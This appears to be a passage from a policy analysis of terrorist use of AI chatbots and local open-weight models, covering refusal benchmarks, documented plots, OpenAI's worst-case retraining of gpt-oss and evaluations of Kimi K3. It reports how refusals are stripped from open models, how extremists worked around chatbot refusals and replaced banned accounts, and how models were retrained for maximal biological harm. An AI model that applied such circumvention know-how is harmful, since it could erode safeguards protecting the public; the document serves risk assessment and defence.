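SecureBio also found that refusals changed over about three months. Refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% after Google added a check to the service people use to reach the model. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A provider can strengthen or weaken its protections this way at any time, for every user at once.

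The two benchmarks tested different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Tech Against Terrorism's finding that the main difference was not between open and closed models. Developers of closed models have put much of their safety effort into biological and chemical weapons, where they fear the greatest harm, while the pilot covered many of the more ordinary aspects of terrorism. The pilot also included only four closed models. It is quite possible that a few closed models are far ahead on biology while closed models in general are no better than open ones on other topics.

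### What an attacker gains by leaving

These tests suggest that refusals on hosted services are a modest obstacle for someone planning a bombing or a shooting. GAO's investigators got what they wanted from all four chatbots they tested within half a day, though an unrestricted version would have saved them some trouble. To that extent, the argument about offline models overstates what is lost, because it compares an unrestricted model with a hosted service that reliably refuses.

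Removing refusals makes a larger difference in biology, where the most cautious closed models refuse nearly every dangerous question put to them directly and an unrestricted version would refuse almost none. But an attacker doesn't have to go offline to avoid those refusals. He could use a hosted open-weight model that answers more than half of such questions with its safety training intact. SecureBio similarly argues that the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. Refusal rates don't measure whether those models are capable enough to help with a biological weapon.

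The pilot sampled only two models, but one complied with every request and the other came close. One fully compliant model is enough to show that refusals can be removed completely, and the October tests found the same pattern in every unrestricted version. The sample probably exaggerates how often removal succeeds, because people presumably publish successful attempts more often than failed ones. This hardly matters for the risk, since an attacker would also choose a version that works.

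Two models are much too few to show how much ability a model loses when its refusals are removed, or whether removal works as well on the largest models, where Hadley says it is harder. The score of about three in October came from a small model. For many plans, an attacker might do better to keep arguing with a leading chatbot than to switch to a weaker model like that one.

Nobody has tested that choice directly. GAO could have given the same task to three groups, one with a hosted chatbot, one with an unrestricted model on a laptop and one with a search engine, and then had experts compare the plans without knowing which group wrote each one. If the laptop group did clearly worse than the chatbot group, the loss of refusals would matter less than Hadley fears. If it did as well or better, that would support his case much more strongly than compliance rates can.

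Even then, the comparison would leave out the value of refusals as a warning to the provider. In the GAO test, these warnings seem to have led to suspensions at most. The risk to an attacker who keeps using an online model therefore depends less on how often the model refuses than on whether anyone reads the flagged conversations and passes them on.

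## Which AI tools attackers have used since 2025

Little evidence so far suggests that attackers are leaving hosted services for local models. In the best-known cases where police, prosecutors or former fighters have named the AI tool, it was an ordinary hosted chatbot, most often ChatGPT. These cases may understate the use of local models, because investigators are more likely to learn about an account with a company than about a model on somebody's laptop.

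### Plots and attacks

Researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague have identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, analyses twelve violent plots supported by AI chatbots. Because it focuses on help with operations, it excludes the many militants and sympathisers who use AI only to make or spread propaganda.

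A plot can be included in a collection like this only if public information connects it to AI, and that information can be vague. The first case is the Montreal teenager arrested in August, who according to the police "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning of an attack". That description could refer to ChatGPT, a model on his own computer, or almost any other AI tool.

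Two other researchers, Broekaert and Webber, keep a database of plots and attacks from 2025 in which someone used AI for operational planning. In Small Wars Journal (2025), they describe people using AI to learn about subjects from secrecy to explosives, to make pictures of the attack they had in mind, and to improve their tactics by talking with it. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) adds that documented plots involving commercially available AI tools increased significantly during 2025. Some of that increase is probably due to growing chatbot use among people generally and to detectives learning to ask about it.

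GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, mentions three cases from the first half of 2025. The attacker in the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas used ChatGPT. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old who carried out a school stabbing had used generative AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack. In New York, a person arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. GNET cautions that it is hard to determine what difference AI made in each case.

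The bombing in Delhi in November 2025 is better documented. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Indian investigators filed a charge sheet in May 2026 against a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch. He reportedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. According to McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism found that the group behind the attack had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT. The two findings may not be independent, because the charge sheet came out weeks earlier. The charge sheet is also an accusation, and it is hard to tell what ChatGPT added if the man also used YouTube.

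Tech Against Terrorism has the largest count, with more than 30 public cases by July 2026 in which AI was used as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Its tracker also covers mass violence without a terrorist motive, which partly explains why the total is so much higher than ICCT's. Those people might have died even if the attackers had not had a chatbot, and a few large attacks could account for most of the deaths.

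Eleven tools is a lot for thirty-odd cases, which suggests that attackers don't share a favourite and may use whichever chatbot they already know. However, the totals do not separate hosted tools from local ones.

### Boko Haram's accounts and subscriptions

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine.

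HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek as the tools reportedly used. Both main factions had units that questioned the chatbots and turned the answers into advice for commanders. These units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves and had to pass their questions up.

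The former members talked about subscriptions and blocked accounts, which suggests they used hosted services. Meta and DeepSeek also publish weights, so somebody could have run their models offline.

Boko Haram was much better placed to set up local models than a teenager at home. Foreign trainers brought laptops to its camps and taught selected commanders to use AI, and one reported session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The group had money and strong reasons to value secrecy, and poor internet access in the region made offline models more useful. If such a group still paid for ordinary subscriptions, the claim that attackers will choose local models looks doubtful.

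The evidence is rather old, though, and accounts of its date conflict. Small Wars Journal dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. By any of these accounts, most of what they described happened when a model that fitted on a laptop was far worse than what a ChatGPT subscription offered, so their choice of tools is a poor guide to what they would use now.

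The former members also had reasons to embellish their accounts, and those from the lower ranks may have only heard about the AI units from others. Several described practical gains, such as stronger explosives. One said the group had learned from AI that it could sometimes make sense to send 20 fighters where it had once sent 200. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

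When a chatbot refused a request, trained users worked around the refusal or asked the foreign trainers for help, and they switched to another account if a company blocked the one they were using. At least some of the companies had therefore noticed something wrong, but losing accounts only inconvenienced the group and did not push it to run models locally. Local models would become more attractive if companies made new accounts harder to open.

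### Extremists' own advice on secrecy

In January 2026 the Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremist content, reported that a user in a pro-ISIS chatroom had posted what he said was a conversation with an "uncensored" AI about an attack. The AI was apparently a hosted service run by someone else rather than the local, unrestricted model that Hadley fears, since the group's *Extremist Content Online* describes a platform with free and paid versions.

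The user also claimed that the paid version would provide instructions for making explosives. The project's researchers tried and failed to get such instructions from the free version, which doesn't settle whether the claim is true. He doesn't seem to have cared much about secrecy, since he told a company about his interest in an attack and then showed the conversation to a chatroom that researchers were reading.

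Islamic State's supporters worry about surveillance, and *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, traces the advice they have given one another about AI. In August 2023, a pro-Islamic State technology outlet published an article on using ChatGPT safely. In June 2025, the magazine of Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan published an article telling readers that using AI was a religious duty. The magazine soon retracted that claim but left the rest of the article up. The article dealt mainly with cloud-based chatbots, and for readers concerned about security it cautiously recommended another hosted chatbot, from a company that advertises its privacy.

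Broekaert and Clarke found that the magazine had a shallow understanding of the technology. That may be the simplest explanation for the lack of interest in local models. The people writing the advice may not have known about them, or may not have thought their readers could manage them. However, one competent supporter could easily fill that gap.

ICCT's researchers also point to work on how extremists learn and share ways to get past chatbots' refusals. Someone with a capable unrestricted model at home would not need these methods. Their use suggests that these extremists either prefer to keep using a familiar chatbot or don't know they could replace it.

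### Familiar tools and private ones

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, the sceptics Hadley was replying to, would have predicted most of this. They asked what makes a technology attractive to terrorists, and reduced 19 desirable qualities from two earlier lists to capability, availability and effect. A tool has to do something useful, the attacker has to be able to get and use it, and it has to produce the result he wants, which for terrorists includes fear. Terrorists were learning how much they could do with knives and vehicles while presidents and prime ministers were warning about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

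CSIS similarly expects terrorists to rely on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms. It notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and that a group that tries something new risks wasting scarce money, embarrassing itself and attracting the attention of the security services. The forecast covers open-weight models as well as commercial ones, since both are widely available.

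Juelich's interviews show that at least one jihadist group, Boko Haram, has used generative AI. This contradicts an observation by the scholar Thomas Hegghammer, cited in the sceptics' May 2026 article, that jihadists appeared not to be using it because they had no operational need for it. But the fighters described using mass-market products for conventional attacks, which is roughly how the sceptics think terrorists adopt technology.

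Hadley replies that a stripped model on private hardware fits the same description. That reply holds only if attackers want secrecy enough to take extra trouble, which depends on whether they think an ordinary chatbot is safe. The sceptics describe language models as often undetectable and safe to use, "or perceived to be so", but they also warn that using one may reveal an attack in advance or leave evidence of it. An attacker who believes, rightly or wrongly, that an ordinary chatbot is safe has no reason to go offline.

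A lone attacker who runs a model locally for privacy also gives up some capability because, as Hadley acknowledges, the largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. A group with money might be able to run those models privately, but the best-documented group was content with subscriptions.

Hadley is more worried about people who radicalise themselves than about organisations, and such people may be the least likely to plan their choice of software. Someone who drifts into planning an attack over months of talking to a chatbot about loneliness, then grievances, then weapons has no obvious moment to stop and install something else. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had such a moment, when OpenAI banned her, but she opened a second account instead.

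Most of the evidence on groups concerns jihadists, who may not be typical. Broekaert and Clarke cite a comparison of extremist movements in which jihadists treated technology as morally neutral, whoever made it. Racially and ethnically motivated extremists distrusted technology companies and preferred to develop their own methods. If that carries over to AI, the far right would have more reason than jihadists to run its own models, and studies of Boko Haram and Islamic State would understate the demand for locally run models.

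Attackers' current habits may also change. According to Broekaert and Clarke, terrorists usually begin with clumsy experiments and improve through repeated attempts, partly because the commercial products they use also improve. Use then spreads quickly, and the authorities respond. Islamic State's drone programme followed a long period of tinkering. Attackers' use of local models could still be at the clumsy stage, when researchers would find hardly any users.

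### Cases that investigators would miss

Known cases will underrepresent local models, because investigators can identify a hosted tool from the provider's records or the user's devices, but can identify a local model only from the machine that ran it.

A made-up example shows how large the undercount of local models could be. If 30 of 100 plotters use a local model and investigators identify the tool in 30% of those cases, they find nine. If the other 70 use a hosted service and investigators identify the tool in 90% of those cases, they find 63. Local models then account for nine of the 72 known cases, or 12.5%.

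Each known case then has an 87.5% chance of involving a hosted model. The chance that all twelve known cases do is 0.875^12, or about 20%. So a researcher could collect twelve cases, find no local models, and conclude that attackers don't use them when almost a third of attackers do. If investigators were equally good at identifying both kinds of tool, the chance of finding no local models would be about 1.4%, and the conclusion would be fairly safe.

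The table repeats the calculation for other shares, using the same identification rates. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real values.

| Plotters who use local models | Local share of known cases | Chance of no local model in 12 known cases | Chance of no local model in 30 known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 4% | About 65% | About 34% |
| 30% | 12.5% | About 20% | About 2% |
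| 50% | 25% | About 3% | Less than 0.1% |

Twelve cases are too few to rule out substantial local use, though it probably isn't the majority. Thirty cases would be much more informative if investigators had identified the tool in each and the cases were independent. They may not be independent, because plotters who meet in the same chatroom will copy one another's choice of software, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten strangers would.

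The absence of local models from the table proves neither that attackers are using them undetected nor that there is no threat. One would expect this absence if attackers hardly ever used local models, but it might also occur if a fair number did.

This bias should affect completed attacks less than foiled plots. Some plots may be discovered only because a provider reports them, which would make plotters who use hosted chatbots more likely to be caught. After a bombing or shooting, the police usually identify the attacker and search their devices, whatever software is on them. The attacks in Las Vegas, Delhi and Tumbler Ridge were all completed, and the attackers all used ChatGPT. These cases are probably better evidence of attackers' preferences than a longer list of arrests, although AI use in an attack comes to light only if somebody looks for it.

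### What a seized computer can show

An examiner with a seized computer can find the model's file and any conversations that the program saved, without a company's cooperation. The file alone is weak evidence, because plenty of people keep models on their computers for ordinary reasons. The conversations are much more useful because they can show when the owner began to think about an attack, which questions he asked, and whether he gave up on a method because the model's answers didn't help. If they survive, they may be as revealing as a provider's logs.

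A model seized from an attacker's disk has one advantage as evidence over an account with an AI company, which is that the file doesn't change. A provider may change or withdraw a hosted model within months, and then nobody can easily check what it would have told the attacker. With the seized file, specialists can put the attacker's questions to the same model under controlled conditions and judge how much the answers would have helped, although the model may answer differently each time. This would measure uplift in a real plot more directly than most cases allow.

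Examiners first have to look for signs of a local model. A detective who knows to ask OpenAI for records may not think to ask whether the suspect ran a model himself, and a suspect's remark that he "used AI" won't prompt the question. Researchers who collect cases could help by recording where the model ran and how investigators found out. They could also separate cases where an examiner searched for a local model and found none from cases where nobody searched. Researchers could learn more about attackers' choices from a dozen computers that were searched and had no local model than from thirty news reports that mention a chatbot.

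Juelich's findings could be checked the same way. If Nigerian forces captured any of the laptops the trainers handed out, those machines might show whether the AI units used only hosted services, and whether that changed after her interviewees left.

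## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Because the weights are public, specialists can study how much a local model could help an attacker without waiting for the police to seize a copy. OpenAI began before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable of harm in biology as they could make it, then compared it with models that people could already use. They did the same for hacking, where retraining made little difference. These tests are still the best-documented attempt to measure how much a hostile user could gain from a model that runs on a single machine.

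OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from existing models, which was probably right at the time. Its tests are weaker evidence that the total risk was acceptable, and open-weight models have improved a lot since then.

### Two sizes of model

The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it fits on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Such processors are usually found in data centres, and gaming cards have much less memory. The smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, has about 21 billion parameters and needs as little as 16 GB, so it can run on many ordinary laptops.

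OpenAI retrained only the larger model, but a lone attacker is more likely to have the hardware for the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, which knows less. On a test of 4,000 short factual questions, without internet access, gpt-oss-20b answered 7% correctly and 91% incorrectly, while the larger model answered 17% correctly and 78% incorrectly. The questions are deliberately hard and aren't about biology, but a model that guesses so often would serve a novice badly if they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

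### The question OpenAI asked

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this measures only the published model, which a determined attacker will modify. They instead asked how capable gpt-oss would be after someone skilled had retrained it to cause harm.

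OpenAI imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. This describes a well-funded organisation much better than a person alone at home, but it suits a worst-case test because such a group could share its modified model.

The researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it further in biology and let it search the web. Refusals of unsafe requests fell almost to zero, while the model's ability on general science questions held up. A skilled team can therefore avoid most of the performance loss that Hadley observed is common in altered models, even if many of the people who post unrestricted versions online do not.

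Before the retraining, gpt-oss-120b was fairly cautious for an open-weight model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER results for 13 open-weight models, and the published gpt-oss-120b had the third-highest refusal rate, refusing 61% of the questions that a model should not answer for the public. SecureBio's own comparison had found no open-weight model that refused even half, so the two teams probably graded answers differently or tested different models.

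### The "High" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, includes a capability threshold called High. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful extra help that enables them to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges from the test results whether a model has reached the threshold, because no single score marks it.

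OpenAI's ratings of two closed models show where it set the High threshold in mid-2025. It had judged o3, a leading reasoning model from that spring, to be below High, but it treated ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July, as High. OpenAI published gpt-oss 19 days later, so the gap between a model it considered safe to release permanently and one it thought needed its strongest safeguards was not very wide.

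OpenAI's o3 was itself a strong model. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety had tested it on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. It outperformed 94% of the experts on the questions they had both answered. A model somewhat worse than o3 could therefore still outscore most virologists on this test.

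### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four sets of questions to compare the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The table gives the retrained model's results, with the expert comparisons from OpenAI's model card.

| What the questions tested | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
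|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge across the stages of a biological threat | Above the experts | Below | About level with all three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above most experts | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below the median expert | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below the strongest experts | Below | Clearly above all three |

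The model card puts o3 first on the second test as well. OpenAI ran the two sets of tests on slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference is too small to matter.

The last row fits OpenAI's conclusion least well. Specialists wrote those questions from procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online, so memorised answers are unlikely. On that test, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of its open-weight rivals even before the retraining. Some of the lead may have come from web search, because the rivals did not have the same tools.

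SecureBio ran four further knowledge tests, and the results were less reassuring than OpenAI's own. On average, the retrained model performed about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. SecureBio also tested it on longer tasks and had experts question it, and found it less reliable and less thorough than o3 in this work. Overall, the retrained gpt-oss appears to have been at or slightly below o3's level, and at or slightly above that of the best open-weight models of the time.

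Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, and the extra biology training contributed less. This is partly reassuring because it suggests that gpt-oss had little hidden ability for a rich attacker to unlock. But it also means that an attacker with far less money could reach most of the ability OpenAI measured. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without refusals appeared after gpt-oss was released.

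An attacker who wants complete secrecy has to give up web search, because search companies and websites may keep records of what the model looked for. OpenAI measured gpt-oss at its most capable, with web search. The most private version, which is the one that worries Hadley, would probably score somewhat lower.

OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model knew by filtering hazardous biology text out of the training data and cutting several biology datasets by about half. The cut had little visible effect. Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cut, to do better in biology, but the two scored about the same.

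### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of a model is all the harm it could enable. Its marginal risk is the harm its release could add beyond what other models already make possible. If ten equally capable models are already available to download, an eleventh has the same absolute risk as each of the others but almost no marginal risk.

OpenAI considered both absolute and marginal risk when deciding whether to release gpt-oss. On absolute risk, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. On marginal risk, OpenAI found that at least one existing open-weight model came close to gpt-oss on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision, but they don't claim that the tests settled it.

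They also say they gave marginal risk more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights. This reasoning is a bit odd, since being unable to withdraw a model or add safeguards later seems at least as good a reason to worry about absolute risk.

Still, the marginal argument has merit, because withholding a model does not stop an attacker who can download another that is just as good. OpenAI's comparison was also stricter than it had to be, because the researchers retrained only their own model. If they had retrained all four models, gpt-oss would probably have stood out less.

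### A baseline that rises

Marginal risk is a problematic standard when every developer uses it, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. When OpenAI began testing, the main open-weight comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss was somewhat ahead of it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests. OpenAI added them to the comparison, found them competitive with gpt-oss, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The new models had lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks, although it would have been just as useful to an attacker as before.

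Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers publish a model only if it scores no more than three points above the best available model. Ten releases could raise the best score from 40% to 70%, while each developer truthfully reported adding very little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of small increases does not take open-weight models past High.

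Reflection compared Beam, the open-weight model it released in November 2026, with 12 others, including gpt-oss-120b. Beam scored 61% on SecureBio's test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 and almost twice the expert reference score of 31%. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited". Its framework defines that rating partly by comparison with similar open-weight models, so a high score can count for less if competitors also score high. Reflection also based the rating on the practical barriers to making a weapon and a small trial with novices.

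Governments may encourage the same approach. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks developers to pay attention to marginal risk. Marginal risk is reasonable to consider as one question among several, but it should be paired with a fixed limit.

The comparison also left out how easy each model is to run, which matters a lot for locally run models. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 are each more than five times the size of gpt-oss-120b, and neither fits on one 80 GB processor. If gpt-oss matched their biology scores, it made roughly the same ability available on much cheaper hardware. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged marginal risk by test scores alone and that ease of running a model could make a difference. This might not matter much to a large organisation, but it could determine whether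 someone working alone can use the model privately at all.

### Who checks the developer

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a standard that changes over time, under its own framework and without external oversight. The last objection is slightly unfair, because OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. But they reviewed only the method, and OpenAI still made the decision to release the model.

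In one of the rejected recommendations, a reviewer asked OpenAI to drop the test on published laboratory procedures from the threshold assessment because the test did not represent real troubleshooting well enough. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. Both positions are defensible, but the test mattered because OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was below High relied heavily on the model's weakness at correcting complicated procedures. This was also one of only two tests in the table where the retrained model did worse than the experts it was measured against.

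Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, published open-weight models of similar capability without comparable tests, according to Özcan and colleagues. Reflection published much more about Beam, but its biology tests used the model as released, not a version retrained for harm. OpenAI did more than its competitors, and it would be unreasonable to criticise it more harshly than developers who published nothing. But without such tests, nobody really knows the baseline of how capable existing models become after retraining, which weakens estimates of how much risk a new model adds. The least cautious developer can also raise that baseline for everyone else.

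### What the scores leave out

OpenAI defined High in terms of what novices could do with a model's help, but its tests of gpt-oss included no novices. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence of how much a beginner would gain in a laboratory.

The test may overstate or understate the risk. Most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so a high score may exaggerate how useful a model would be to an attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that models can also appear more capable than they are if the test questions resemble their training data. But Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have reached the model's full ability, because their biology data was limited and their tools were simple. A better-equipped team, or the same team a year later, might get better results from the same weights.

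Small differences between models' scores on SecureBio's pathogen test mean little, because the test has only 100 questions. A model that scored 60% could easily have scored ten points higher or lower on a different 100 questions of the same kind. Comparing models on identical questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Five of Reflection's 13 models finished within one point of each other, so Beam's first place on that test is close to a tie. Any rule that a new model must add only a little risk is therefore hard to enforce, because the test may not be able to detect such a small increase.

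### Biology scores in 2026

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model, and compared it with leading closed and open-weight models on four knowledge tests. No open-weight model beat GPT-5.5 on any of them. The next table shows its scores and the best open-weight scores Reflection reported seven months later. It leaves out the virology test because GPT-5.5 also answered questions that included images, while Reflection used only text.

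| SecureBio test | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 before release, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |
| Rare specialist knowledge | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

Two different teams ran these tests, so a gap of a few points shouldn't count for much. Open-weight models seem to have roughly caught up with GPT-5.5 on routine molecular biology and to be slightly behind it on the other two. Closed models have also improved since then. Open-weight models are furthest behind on rare specialist knowledge, where SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives OpenAI's next flagship, from June, 68%, about 20 points above Kimi K3.

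The best open-weight models have probably also overtaken o3. Six that Reflection tested scored between 50% and 56% on the text questions of the virology test, compared with o3's 43.8% on an earlier version that included images. The comparison is rough because text questions may be easier for a model. Experts averaged 21% on the text questions and 22% on the earlier version, which suggests that the text questions weren't much easier for people. But all six models are far too large to run on an ordinary home computer.

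For models that run on one machine, the evidence is more indirect. In SecureBio's 2025 tests, the retrained gpt-oss-120b had already performed about as well as o3, though it used web search and ran on a processor that few people own. Even without retraining, gpt-oss-120b scored at least 48% on the pathogen test and 43% on molecular biology in Reflection's results, well above the expert reference scores.

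The strongest evidence about cheaper hardware is Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate that models run on a single gaming card lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so if the estimate still holds, home machines reached o3's general level by April 2026 at the latest. Even with an 18-month lag, they would have reached it in October 2026.

The lag could, however, be longer in biology than Epoch AI's estimate implies, because the estimate is based on general ability rather than knowledge of biology. A small model has less room for obscure facts, as the difference between the two versions of gpt-oss shows, and someone who is offline can't make up for that by searching the web.

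Still, the best models for a single home machine probably now match o3 on biology tests, and some may exceed it. Someone could check this for little money by giving SecureBio's questions to o3 and to the best current models that fit on a gaming card, with refusals removed and no web access. Exceeding o3 would not in itself mean reaching OpenAI's High threshold, because OpenAI placed o3 below it. But in August 2025 OpenAI could offer the reassurance that even a hostile expert with a large budget had not clearly pushed gpt-oss beyond o3, and developers of the best small models probably can't say the same of their models today.

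## Kimi K3 and open models too large for a home computer

Small models that fit on one gaming card can probably match a leading closed model from the spring of 2025 at answering biology questions. The largest open-weight models are even better, but far too big for a home computer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Nearly everyone who uses it presumably runs it on a company's machine, so someone other than the user could in principle see the requests.

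For now, an attacker has to choose between the most capable open models and complete secrecy. The protection this gives depends on whether hosting companies monitor how their customers use the models, and on how soon smaller models catch up.

### From hosted service to public file

Moonshot started serving K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had carried a countdown to the weights' release. For the eleven days between those dates, K3 was in practice a closed model, and Moonshot could have withdrawn it or added protections for every user at once.

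Moonshot lost that control almost immediately. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models. Most charged the same price as Moonshot.

The licence leaves Moonshot some influence over the larger hosting companies. A business that sells access to AI models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The clause does not mention safety, but Moonshot could use those agreements to require misuse classifiers or referrals. Smaller hosting companies don't have to sign one, and a company that wanted to attract criminals would be unlikely to worry about the licence.

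Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, argues that most AI policy assumes a few companies run closed models and can screen requests and check customers. He thinks publishing the weights of a model like K3 breaks that assumption. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Moonshot, though he also expects K3 to bring a vast range of benefits. He is right that Moonshot can no longer screen everyone who uses K3. But a model this large still needs a data centre, and the data centre's operator could do some of the screening.

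### Hacking tests by two governments

Four days before the weights came out, the British and American governments' AI institutes published the results of a joint test. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

In one test, the model was given a way into a simulated company network of about 20 machines and had to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June.

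K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which the average doesn't show. The two best closed models finished in six and seven out of ten. If K3's true chance of success were 10% each time, and the attempts were independent, it would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Repeated attempts would be harder on a real network, which has staff and software that notice intruders. The simulated network had neither, and its designers had put in a route for the attacker to find.

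K3 looked weaker at writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best models reached it in 20 of 41 cases on average.

These comparisons measure what the models can do, but an attacker may not be able to use all of it. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. A hostile customer could therefore use all of K3's weaker ability, but only as much of the American models' ability as their safeguards allow.

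The results are only loosely relevant to mass-casualty attacks, because being good at breaking into company networks does not make someone good at building a weapon.

### Biology and chemistry

Neither government seems to have published an assessment of K3's abilities in biology or chemistry. They may have run the tests and kept the results private, which would be reasonable if the details were dangerous. But one sentence on whether K3 was better or worse than a named closed model would have revealed little. Without it, outsiders have to rely on other sources.

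*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test a model for this kind of misuse: automated tests, probing by experts, and trials that compare people with and without the model. The fullest public evidence on K3 in biology is a set of automated tests by Reflection AI, a competitor, published in November, about four months after the weights came out. K3 scored near the top on most of the knowledge tests. It refused at most 36% of the BioTIER questions that a model should not answer for the public, while Reflection's own Beam refused 65%. In a small planning exercise that Reflection ran, most of the novices who used K3 scored zero.

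*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 in August, within two weeks of its release, on honesty, persuasion, resistance to manipulation and dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications. Such an early independent audit is useful, but it does not replace tests by people with access to classified information about weapons.

Nobody appears to have run the kind of worst-case test on K3 that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Reflection's scores describe K3 roughly as Moonshot released it, so they are a poor guide to what a well-funded group could turn it into. K3 is also much larger than the model OpenAI tested.

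### The hardware K3 needs

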